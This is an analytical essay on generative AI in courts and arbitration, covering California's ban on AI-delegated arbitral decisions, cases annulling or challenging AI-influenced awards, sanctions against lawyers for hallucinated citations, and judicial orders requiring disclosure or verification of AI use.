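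A California law enacted on September 30, 2026 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). An arbitrator who starts from the AI's analysis of the key issues may be breaking the law if that analysis is part of the process, though perhaps nothing has been delegated if the arbitrator's review makes the analysis their own. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that an earlier version of the law, with similar wording, would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable". The law may also face a challenge. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal arbitration law.

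Someone who fully accepts the fourth view might drop the requirement for human approval. A person who signs fifty AI awards a day gives each one little scrutiny. It might be more honest to let the AI decide openly and reserve human review for cases where the loser objects. This would conflict with the EU AI Act's principle that a human makes the final decision in court, but private parties have more freedom.

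### What the courts have said about AI awards

The first well-known American challenge to an arbitration award based on AI use ended without resolving the issue. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games through Valve's Steam platform, claimed that Valve's conduct had raised its prices and cost him an estimated $3,266.72. He filed for arbitration in October 2023, and the arbitrator joined his case with those of 22 other people. After a two-week hearing, the arbitrator rejected all his claims in January 2025.

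LaPaglia asked a federal court to cancel the award, arguing among other things that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reports LaPaglia's allegation that the arbitrator had spoken of using AI to write articles and of wanting to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galapagos Islands. Neither remark shows that AI wrote the award, let alone decided the case.

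In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction on December 9, without ruling on the allegation. The petition raised no question of federal law, and LaPaglia hadn't shown that more than $75,000 was at stake. Valve told the court that a Washington state court had already confirmed the award.

A Canadian court did reach the question. In August 2025, a Montreal arbitrator sided with a health authority in a dispute over the notice provisions of an agreement. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that he cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that don't exist, as well as a real labor tribunal decision that did not support his point. On April 22, 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the arbitrator's award and gave the parties 60 days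 to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the annulment the first publicly reported one of its kind. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it drive the decision. Supporters of the fourth view can agree with the result, because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide and never consented to having a program do it.

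The invented authorities also made the case unusually easy to prove. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI when there are no invented authorities. The same question applies to judges' rulings.

### Consent, and an appeal that means something

These cases show a weakness in the argument from consent. Supporters would let parties choose a machine if the loser can appeal, but American courts review arbitration awards very lightly. Horton explains that a federal court can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, but generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubts that a single hallucinated citation would be enough to set an award aside. If an AI misread the contract but followed the agreed procedure, the loser would probably have no remedy.

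The parties could solve this in their contract by giving the loser a fresh hearing before a human. This may be affordable. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI decision costs $200 and a human hearing costs $4,000. Human hearings for 1,000 disputes would cost $4 million. If AI decided them all and 15% went to a fresh hearing, the total would be $800,000. The AI system would stay cheaper until 95% of cases went to a fresh hearing. But if the loser has to pay the $4,000, the people with small claims whom this view is supposed to help will rarely request one.

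Consent can also be weak. LaPaglia agreed to arbitrate through the Steam Subscriber Agreement, the standard terms for holding an account. The AAA requires both sides to agree to the AI Arbitrator, but according to Quinn Emanuel they can do so before any dispute arises. Two construction companies with lawyers have a real choice about whether to agree. But the AAA expects to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes, where one side usually writes the contract and the other signs it to get a job or open an account. Agreement after a dispute begins would be better evidence of consent, but it would be rarer, because the side that benefits from delay has little reason to agree.

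It is also unsettled whether American courts would enforce an award that no human had approved. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the federal arbitration statute of 1925 basically requires courts to enforce agreements according to their terms, but she still considered an award made solely by AI questionable.

### One mistake in every case

Human judges make different mistakes, while a widely used model can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 10,000 tenants sue for their deposits. Human judges get 8% of the cases wrong, and the 800 mistakes fall more or less at random. A model gets only 3% wrong, but all 300 mistakes involve tenants with oral leases, and every one of those tenants loses. Using the model would in effect abolish those tenants' right to recover their deposits, even though it makes far fewer mistakes overall.

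Disagreement among judges also helps lawyers find errors. A tenant with an oral lease who loses before one judge can cite another who ruled the other way. If every court uses the same model, the tenant may have no conflicting ruling to cite, and the mistake can start to look like settled law.

Supporters answer that a repeated mistake is easier to find and fix. If reviewers checked 100 of the 10,000 rulings at random, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the oral-lease cases. Once they recognized the problem, the court could search its records, reopen all 300 cases and correct the model. No one can do that with 800 unrelated mistakes by dozens of judges. The reply is convincing if the court pays people to redo a sample from the original evidence, without seeing the model's ruling first. A court that adopted AI because it was short of judges may be tempted to skip this.

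### Reasons, oaths and being heard

A losing party is entitled to know why they lost, but a model's written reasons may not describe how it reached its result. For example, an AI award might list late notice as the reason a roofer lost. If changing only the company name in the file makes the roofer win, late notice wasn't the real reason.

Human reasons have the same defect, since a judge moved by sympathy for a defendant rarely says so in the opinion. With a model, investigators can at least change a party's name and rerun the case to see whether the decision changes, provided the operator has kept the exact version that made it. They would catch only the influences they thought to test. The most important question on appeal, though, is whether the stated reasons justify the result, and a human reviewer can assess that without knowing what happened inside the model.

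One of the British judges said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name". A program can't be responsible in that way, because it takes no oath and has no career to lose. Supporters would hold whoever runs the system responsible. That operator could be required to publish error rates, pay for rehearings and withdraw a model that fails. In the United States, litigants harmed by a bad decision already depend mostly on appeal, because judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings. But sharing responsibility can leave nobody responsible, particularly if the court blames the developer and the developer blames the court's instructions.

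Even a machine with a perfect record might lack authority. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, notes that people accept a successful operation whether a surgeon or a robot performed it. Law may be different, because its authority may depend on people giving reasons to one another. The paper discusses Frank Pasquale's argument that due process means being heard by a person who must respond in good faith. Avery leaves the question open, allowing that signatures, votes and public reasons may be enough whoever writes the first draft.

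This objection is strongest for courts whose rulings bind people outside the case. An award in a roofing dispute binds a roofer and a builder who agreed to the process, and it normally sets no precedent. A machine's decision may also be better than no hearing for someone who would otherwise not get one.

The British judges raised a more practical version of the objection. They described trials as cathartic, because a person who loses after a fair hearing can say they understand why and move on. Someone who lost a £500 claim decided by a program might accept the result or feel that nobody had listened. The savings from AI decisions depend partly on which reaction is more common, since people who don't accept a decision are more likely to appeal it.

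## Do sanctions for invented citations punish poor judgment or only unchecked text?

The first view lets lawyers hand drafting to AI because they answer for the result, so it depends on penalties. Courts now fine, suspend and remove lawyers over invented cases, which supporters can cite as evidence that judgment stays with the lawyer. But a lawyer can check every citation in a brief and still have let a program choose the argument. If courts punish only unchecked citations, lawyers have a stronger reason to check the text than to do the thinking themselves.

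If courts cared mainly about legal judgment, they would presumably go easier on lawyers whose citations were false but whose legal argument was right. Lawyers asked for leniency on that ground in two of the best-documented cases, *Lacey v. State Farm* and *Johnson v. Dunn*, but the request didn't help in either case.

### Standing by the fake cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline over an injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the case. His two lawyers used ChatGPT because their limited research subscription made federal cases hard to find. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

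On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls this the first high-profile case of a lawyer using hallucinated authority in a brief. Castel found bad faith in the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and in their misleading statements to the court. According to Charlotin, Castel punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for doubling down, as well as for the original error.

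Finding authorities and deciding which ones matter takes judgment, so the *Mata* lawyers delegated some of their judgment when they had ChatGPT search for cases. If ChatGPT had returned six real cases and the lawyers had looked up each one, they would have delegated the same search, but Judge Castel would have had no grounds to sanction them.

Later penalties also depended heavily on what lawyers did after someone caught the error. Vaquill, a legal data company, has compared several of the orders. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practicing before it for six months, and wrote that an early admission and apology might have reduced the penalty. A Colorado lawyer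 found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet about it and then falsely blamed an intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day but put most of the suspension on hold.

Hiding a mistake from a judge is poor judgment in the everyday sense, but it is a different failing from letting a program choose the client's arguments, which a lawyer can do while being completely honest with the court.

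### An outline that passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, the insurer refused to hand over documents that it claimed were confidential legal communications. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to run part of the case on its behalf. He describes what happened in a 2025 order for the federal court that covers Los Angeles (C.D. Cal.).

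Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the policyholder, Jacqueline Lacey. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who worked its research into the text. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know that AI had produced the outline, and they didn't ask. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

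Wilner caught the errors himself. He had found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked them up to learn more. He wrote that he came close to including them in an order. When he emailed the lawyers about two citations he couldn't confirm, they sent a revised brief the same day that omitted those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. In the covering email, they thanked him for catching what they called inadvertent mistakes. He learned that AI was involved only after he formally ordered the lawyers to explain.

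Wilner decided that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He struck the briefs, refused Lacey's request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, most of it to cover his own fees for dealing with the problem. He did not punish the individual lawyers, because he considered their admissions and apologies sincere.

Wilner's order gives some support to the view that sanctions punish poor judgment. He objected to the delegation as well as the missing check, writing that "no reasonably competent attorney should out-source research and writing to this technology". Taken literally, that would require sanctioning even a lawyer who used AI for research and then verified everything, but Wilner didn't go that far. He added that his objection applied particularly when there was no attempt at verification, and he relied on three failures: the lawyers hid their use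 of AI, didn't check the citations and filed a second defective brief. He called the point that the invented material had described the law fairly accurately "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense".

Lacey had done nothing wrong, as Wilner acknowledged, but she lost the motion. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended another case over false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the citations. Ending a client's case does little to protect someone who hired a lawyer for their judgment, although the threat of such a penalty may make other lawyers more careful.

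### Signing what a colleague added

The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in northern Alabama, used AI for less of their work and received a harsher penalty. They represented the former head of the state's prison system, whom a prisoner named Frankie Johnson had sued. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, drafted two motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one seeking documents and written answers from him. Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points: that one part of evidence-gathering can go ahead while the parties argue about another, and that boilerplate objections don't count. Reeves added the results without looking them up. All five citations were false, and Johnson's lawyers noticed.

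Cranford proofread Reeves's additions for typos and grammar, then signed and filed both motions. He said he didn't normally check citations from his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the practice group and whose name was on both motions, hadn't read the first. He skimmed the second on a Sunday evening, looking mainly at the facts and headings, and approved it within about 15 minutes. Neither he nor Cranford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

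The court publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It had some trouble finding a rule they had broken. Rule 11 doesn't cover motions about evidence-gathering, and Rule 3.3 forbids only false statements that a lawyer knows to be false. That left the court's inherent power to discipline the lawyers who appear before it, which it could use only for bad faith or something close to it. The court found that signing without any check met this standard, even for the two lawyers who had trusted a colleague.

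The firm pointed out that its corrected motions reached the same legal conclusions with real cases. The court called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions, reasoning that a reduction would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusion to use unverified AI. So the court punished three lawyers whose position on the law was sound. They had chosen the points themselves, or at least Reeves had, and used AI to find support for them. In *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition Set Out*, Berman (2026) answers no, citing *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*.

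In *Johnson*, the court also distinguished invented citations from typing errors and from authorities whose meaning is open to reasonable debate. A lawyer who reads a case and interprets it in a questionable way has used judgment, perhaps badly, but hasn't done what Reeves did.

The carelessness also wasn't new. Lunsford told the court that his team usually took authorities from its earlier briefs. The court noted that the team apparently reused this material without verifying it, and that he didn't require anyone to check the research in each case. The habit would have seemed harmless as long as the old briefs cited real decisions.

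### When local lawyers sign

In *Withers*, both sides cited cases that did not exist. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. A lawyer from another state generally needs a local lawyer, called local counsel, to appear in a case like this. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides + "Rubberstamp[ing]" by "Local Counsel* reports that out-of-state lawyers drafted the briefs for both Withers and the city. According to FindLaw, the false citations appeared in two of the city's filings and in Withers's response, and all four lawyers had signed.

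Judge Sharion Aycock ordered the four lawyers to explain why she should not sanction them, and both sides then asked to submit corrected filings. On June 8, 2026, she removed all four from the case. She barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years and imposed fines totaling $8,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). She also ordered the lawyer whose firm had a written verification policy to attend training on AI tools. Williams observes that the policy didn't say how much checking this tool and task required. That is a fair criticism of many policies, but lawyers hardly need such guidance to check whether a case exists.

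Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them and spared the third, the local counsel, who took responsibility for the errors but said he had received the filing at the last minute. The judge seems to have adjusted the penalties to each lawyer's chance to prevent the errors.

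In *Ayinde*, which England's High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. The court decided that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them. It referred the lawyers to their professional regulators and left most of the punishment to those bodies. It also warned that in future cases it would ask whether the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers had done enough to prevent such conduct.

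American courts have also examined managers' conduct, though often to excuse the firm. In *Johnson*, Butler Snow escaped sanctions because it had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and responded thoroughly once the errors were discovered. A regulator can examine a lawyer's work across many cases, so it is in principle better placed than a trial judge to notice someone who routinely lets a program make the decisions. But the regulators in *Ayinde* received a referral only because some citations were fake.

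### Witnesses who never testified

In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt for failing to verify a brief whose fabrications went beyond case law. Aarons was appealing a client's murder conviction and life sentence. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story, reports that the court had ordered him in August to explain the material. The court also said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

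Of these cases, Aarons's probably comes closest to a real loss of judgment. An appeal lawyer's main job is to find trial mistakes worth raising, and the transcript is where to look for them. A lawyer who depends on a summary reads only about the parts of the trial that the program selected. The justices accused Aarons of a lack of concern for his client, which suggests they saw more at stake than accuracy.

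But the justices had something to punish only because of the false testimony. Suppose every sentence of the summary had been accurate, but it had left out the defense's objection to evidence that the trial judge wrongly admitted. Aarons would have filed a truthful brief without the client's best argument. The justices would have had no reason to call a hearing, and the client, who now has a new lawyer and a pending appeal, would have been worse off.

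### Real cases that say something else

As lawyers learn to look up case names, more of the errors that reach court involve real decisions. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the appeals court in *Fletcher*, which found that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". It also quotes another appeals court, in *United States v. Farris*, which held that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions they submit". Verifying a proposition takes more work than verifying a citation, because someone has to read and understand the decision.

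*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's business court, shows how a lawyer can correct a brief's text without fixing its account of the law. Brinsa describes the case in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. Richard Rollo used an AI search tool to help draft and condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In January 2026 the other side told the court that the quotations were fabricated and the law was misstated. The next day Rollo filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

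Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered the lawyer to personally pay $2,500, even though his clients had won the fee dispute. She excused his firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. She saw no point in ordering him to take a course on AI ethics, since he had already taken several and chaired the firm's AI subcommittee.

Other courts have ruled similarly. According to Vaquill, a federal court in Oregon found that lawyers had corrected nothing by deleting fake cases while keeping the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, and it called this a coverup. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the judge objected to inaccurate holdings as well as fictitious cases.

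These orders support the first view better than the ones about fake cases do, because a lawyer can comply with them only by reading the law and thinking about whether it fits. But the lawyers in *Leiske* and *Farris* got into trouble for leaving propositions unverified rather than for misunderstanding decisions they had read. The exception in *Johnson* for reasonable debate would probably have protected a lawyer who had studied the same decisions and drawn a weak but honest conclusion.

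### What the growing count includes

Charlotin's database is the usual source for how common these cases have become. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on AI-hallucinated content. It leaves out mere accusations, apart from some rulings where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and it doesn't try to track every fake citation. Vaquill found 2,184 cases listed on October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Williams cites more than 2,293.

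The database includes warnings and orders to explain, and most of the American entries involve people without lawyers, so it is inaccurate to describe them all as sanctions against lawyers. The figures below are Vaquill's counts for the United States.

| American entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyers, 2024 | 14 |
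| Lawyers, 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, 2026 to October | 361 |
| Lawyer entries marked as a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries with a payment above $1 | 158 |

The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case. These amounts include awards of the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

About 59% of the American entries therefore involve someone with no professional judgment to delegate. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, was not surprised that people who can't afford lawyers depend on cheap AI tools, but she called it a scandal that the tools had failed so many of them. A fine may make such a person more careful next time, but they can't learn from it how to tell a strong claim from a weak one.

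The rise since 2023 is steep, but it can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Judges and opponents have also become much more suspicious. The database also can't show whether lawyers are handing their judgment over to AI. It includes a brief only if a court noticed something false in it, so a brief that cites ten real cases but misses the only one that matters will never appear.

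Measured error rates for the tools themselves would help, but the best-known ones, Magesh and colleagues' 17% to 33%, describe products from 2024. Of the four studies of legal AI that Williams reviews, only theirs measured errors in commercial research tools. Liu and colleagues' newer figures are for a general chatbot, so they don't show whether research tools have improved.

Specialist tools have not eliminated invented citations. Only 117 of the American lawyer entries name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT, and between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers. The lawyer in *Farris* had used CoCounsel, from the company behind the Westlaw legal database. These numbers don't show that one tool is safer than another, because nobody knows how often lawyers used each of them without trouble.

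### One brief with five defects

Suppose a bakery buys an oven for $60,000. The oven catches fire, the bakery closes for two months and it loses $300,000. The contract limits the supplier's liability to the price of the oven, and the supplier asks the court to enforce that limit. The supplier has also had to hand over its emails, which show that it knew before the sale that the thermostat was faulty. The bakery's lawyer has an AI tool draft the response, and the draft has five defects:

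- It cites a case that does not exist.
- It quotes a sentence that the decision it names does not contain.
- It cites a real decision for the rule that a liability limit never protects the seller of a defective product. In fact the court in that case refused to enforce the limit because the seller had hidden the defect.
- It leaves out last year's ruling by the state's highest court, which held that these limits bind businesses unless the seller was dishonest.
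- Its main argument is that the limit is too unfair to enforce. That is a respectable argument, but courts seldom accept it from a business. The bakery would do much better to argue that the supplier concealed the fault.

| Defect | Who could find it | Have courts sanctioned it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake case | Anyone with a legal database | Yes, in *Mata*, *Withers* and many others |
| False quotation | Anyone who opens the decision | Yes, in *Leiske*, and *Fletcher* |
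| Misread holding | Someone who reads the decision carefully | Yes, when a lawyer files it unverified, as in *Leiske* |
| Missing controlling case | Someone who knows the field or repeats the research | Sometimes, in cases older than AI |
| Poorly chosen argument | Someone who knows both the law and the emails | Not in any of the AI cases from *Mata* to *Leiske* |

Software can help with the entries at the top of this table. Williams describes how Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on briefs with planted errors. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names but were unreliable on wrong page references and misrepresented content. The one that caught the most errors found 83% of them but also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer who relied on such a checker would remove a fake case but might well leave in a real one that the brief misrepresents.

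A lawyer who left the research to an AI tool and never saw the omitted ruling hasn't broken Rule 3.3, which covers only what a lawyer knows. The competence rule may still apply, but someone would have to complain first.

Courts have also disagreed about whether Rule 11 allows sanctions for failing to cite an unfavorable case. In *Golden Eagle v. Burroughs* (1986), a federal appeals court reversed sanctions that a trial judge had imposed partly because a firm failed to cite authority against its client. Two years later, in *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia*, another appeals court upheld sanctions against lawyers who had sought an emergency order without citing controlling cases that hurt them. Both decisions came before the 1993 changes to Rule 11. *Jorgenson* shows that a court can punish an omission, at least when the missing case is obvious and leaving it out helps the lawyer.

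The supplier's lawyer has a reason to point out the missing ruling, but not the badly chosen argument. That lawyer may well see that concealment was the better point, but benefits from keeping quiet. The bakery's own lawyer made the mistake, the judge may never see the emails, and the bakery's owner knows about the emails but not the law.

Rule 11 wouldn't help even if someone did complain, because it requires an argument to be nonfrivolous, and the unfairness argument meets that standard. The bakery could sue its lawyer for malpractice, but it would have to show that the other argument would have done better. Criminal defendants can challenge a conviction over their lawyer's poor work, but in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to be highly deferential to lawyers' strategic choices.

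The courts have sensible reasons for this restraint. Almost any losing argument looks like a bad choice afterward, and lawyers who feared a fine for losing would stop making unusual arguments, some of which deserve to win. Opponents would also demand sanctions constantly. So courts left most bad strategy unpunished long before AI, and a supporter of the first view can reasonably say that clients, malpractice suits and reputation have always had to deter it. But those safeguards work slowly and depend on someone noticing that a better argument existed.

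Checking can also improve judgment without any court requiring it. If the bakery's lawyer opens the misread decision to verify it, they will learn that the case was decided on a hidden defect. If they have also read the emails, they may realize that concealment should have been the main argument. This is the best reason to think that sanctions for false text protect more than text. But it works only if the lawyer reads the whole decision and knows the client's file; a quick search for the case name is not enough. The News' *Lawyering is thinking* (2026), an opinion piece by a lawyer, adds that a mistake in framing the issues at the start carries through the research and drafting. By the time the bakery's lawyer reads the cited decisions, the tool has already selected most of them to suit the unfairness argument.

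### Auditing briefs whose citations are all real

In the fallout from *Johnson*, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review the Alabama lawyers' federal filings since April 2023, which came close to the audit this question needs. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no other fabricated authorities, and no real ones that were irrelevant to the point they were cited for. The review was thorough and reassured the court. But the reviewers checked only the citations that were there, so they would have passed the bakery's brief once someone had fixed its first three defects.

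For a better test, researchers could collect briefs with accurate citations on similar legal questions, some that lawyers drafted with AI and some without. Experienced lawyers who didn't know which briefs involved AI would get the client's file, research the question from scratch, and write down the controlling cases and the best argument before reading the brief. The researchers could then count how often each group of briefs missed a controlling case or led with a clearly weaker argument. Two lawyers should review each brief, since good lawyers often disagree about which argument is best.

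The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of briefs written without AI miss a controlling case. Under the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need about 200 briefs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 20% among briefs written with AI. Detecting a rise to 15% would take nearly 700 in each. If two reviewers each spent a day on every brief, the smaller study would take 800 days of skilled work. Clients would also have to agree to open their files.

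A clear increase in missing cases or weak arguments would show that lawyers can satisfy the courts on citations while serving their clients worse. If the two groups came out equal, clients could take some comfort, but it could mean either that the lawyers kept control of the argument or that the tool chose as well as they would have. To find out which, the researchers would need to ask each lawyer which arguments they had rejected and why, preferably before the case ended. They would also have to rely mostly on lawyers to tell them which briefs involved AI.

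## Do disclosure orders and certifications make lawyers check?

Sanctions come too late to keep a false citation out of court, so many judges have tried to make lawyers check before they file. These judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, certify that someone verified its output, or both. They began in mid-2023, when the invented cases in *Mata* were in the news. By February 2024, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges had issued a total of 23 standing orders. By late 2025, a list kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, which also covers state courts, included 190 measures that required disclosure or verification, 479 that urged caution and only 5 that prohibited AI.

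### What each kind of order controls

Sharon Coleman, a federal judge in Chicago, does not allow lawyers to use AI to "draft memoranda", the written arguments that accompany a motion. In National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), Ryan Walter points out that lawyers could still use AI for the research, write the memorandum themselves and file it with invented cases. Coleman's ban covers the writing but not the search for authorities, which takes more judgment than the writing does.

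Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, makes a similar distinction. His October 2025 rules, which Ropes & Gray summarizes, require a party to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a document. If AI drafted part of the document, the party must also certify that a person checked it. The party doesn't have to certify a check if AI only did the research, even though AI research can produce an invented case just as easily.

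The federal trial court in western North Carolina took nearly the opposite approach in June 2024. Its standing order requires a certificate that nobody used AI for the research, apart from the AI built into Westlaw, Lexis and two other standard databases. Lawyers may still use AI to draft the text. The certificate must also state that a lawyer or a supervised paralegal has checked every citation, including whether it supports the point. The limit on research tools comes closer to governing judgment than anything in the other orders described here, because it restricts which programs may help choose the authorities. The citation requirement governs verification, and it is demanding because someone has to read the cases. But the exemption for database AI may be too generous, because the commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested also gave many wrong answers.

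Most of the early orders let lawyers use AI for anything, provided they disclosed it and vouched for the result. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, issued one on June 6, 2023, according to EDRM's *Judicial Orders*. Anyone who uses AI in any way to prepare a filing for him must disclose it and certify that every citation to the law or the record is accurate. Miami's state trial court adopted a similar requirement in the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), which took effect in January. Penalties in Miami and neighboring Broward County can range from striking the filing to contempt proceedings and referral for discipline, according to Jacksonville Daily Record's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*. The certification is the part of these rules that covers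 checking, since the disclosure only gives the judge information.

Other courts only remind lawyers what their signature on a filing already commits them to. Federal judge Johnston's standing order in northern Illinois tells anyone using AI to comply with Rule 11 and the other existing rules. eDiscovery Today's *AI Certification* (2023) reproduces the order.

New York adopted this approach statewide in Part 161 of its court rules, which took effect on June 1, 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out the policy that lawyers and parties may use AI and should not have to disclose it when they file. It encourages judges who want a rule anyway to adopt a model rule, under which anyone who signs an AI-assisted paper certifies that they reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes "or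 other material". "Other material" would cover invented witnesses like those in Stephen Aarons's brief.

Anyone who signs a court filing in Florida now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", under the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and a rule amendment issued the same day. The amended rule doesn't mention AI. An older clause requires good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the new clause has no such qualification. A lawyer who checks carefully but misses a fake case therefore seems to break the rule, though a judge need not impose a sanction. It is less clear whether a lawyer has "accurately cited" a real case that doesn't support the point.

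| Order | What it requires | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Coleman | No AI drafting of memoranda | Expression |
| Western North Carolina | No AI research outside standard databases, and a check of every citation | Judgment, indirectly, and verification |
| Judge Baylson, and Miami in January 2026 | Disclosure of AI use and a certificate of accuracy | Verification |
| New York's model rule | Careful review, which the signature certifies | Verification |
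| Florida's amended rule | A representation that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Verification |

A few rules do mention judgment. One, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, lets lawyers use their "professional legal judgment" to decide whether AI would serve the client best, but says technology should never replace their independent judgment. A court could require lawyers to certify that it hadn't, but the certificate would be easy to sign and almost impossible for an opponent to prove false.

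### Judge Starr's two objections

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, wrote one of the first certification orders in May 2023 (reprinted in full in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*). The order required every lawyer to file a certificate stating either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing, or that a person had checked the AI's language for accuracy against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

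Starr thought AI was useful for divorce forms, for catching errors in documents and for predicting a judge's questions. He objected to using it to write briefs because AI programs invent quotations and citations, and because neither the programs nor their designers have sworn an oath, as lawyers do, to set aside their biases and uphold the law. He wrote that such programs "hold no allegiance to any client" and act on "programming rather than principle".

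The certificate answers the first objection well, because someone who looks up a case will learn whether it exists and whether it contains the quotation. But it does not answer the second. In the bakery's dispute over the oven, a person with a legal database could confirm every authority in the brief about unfairness without learning that the program had passed over the supplier's concealment, which a lawyer loyal to the bakery would have put first. The person checking may not have sworn an oath either, because Starr asked only for "a human being", which includes a paralegal.

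Starr could reasonably reply, as supporters of the first view do, that the lawyer who signs the brief supplies the missing oath. His order also made lawyers acknowledge that Rule 11 holds them responsible for everything they file, even if AI drafted it. But then the signature would be meeting the objection, as it did before certificates existed, and the certificate would not. The signature meets it only if the lawyer considers the brief's arguments as well as the accuracy of its citations.

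The order also let a party ask permission to use a platform by explaining why the platform was accurate and reliable enough for legal briefing. A good test could show that a program was accurate, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that it had allegiance to a client.

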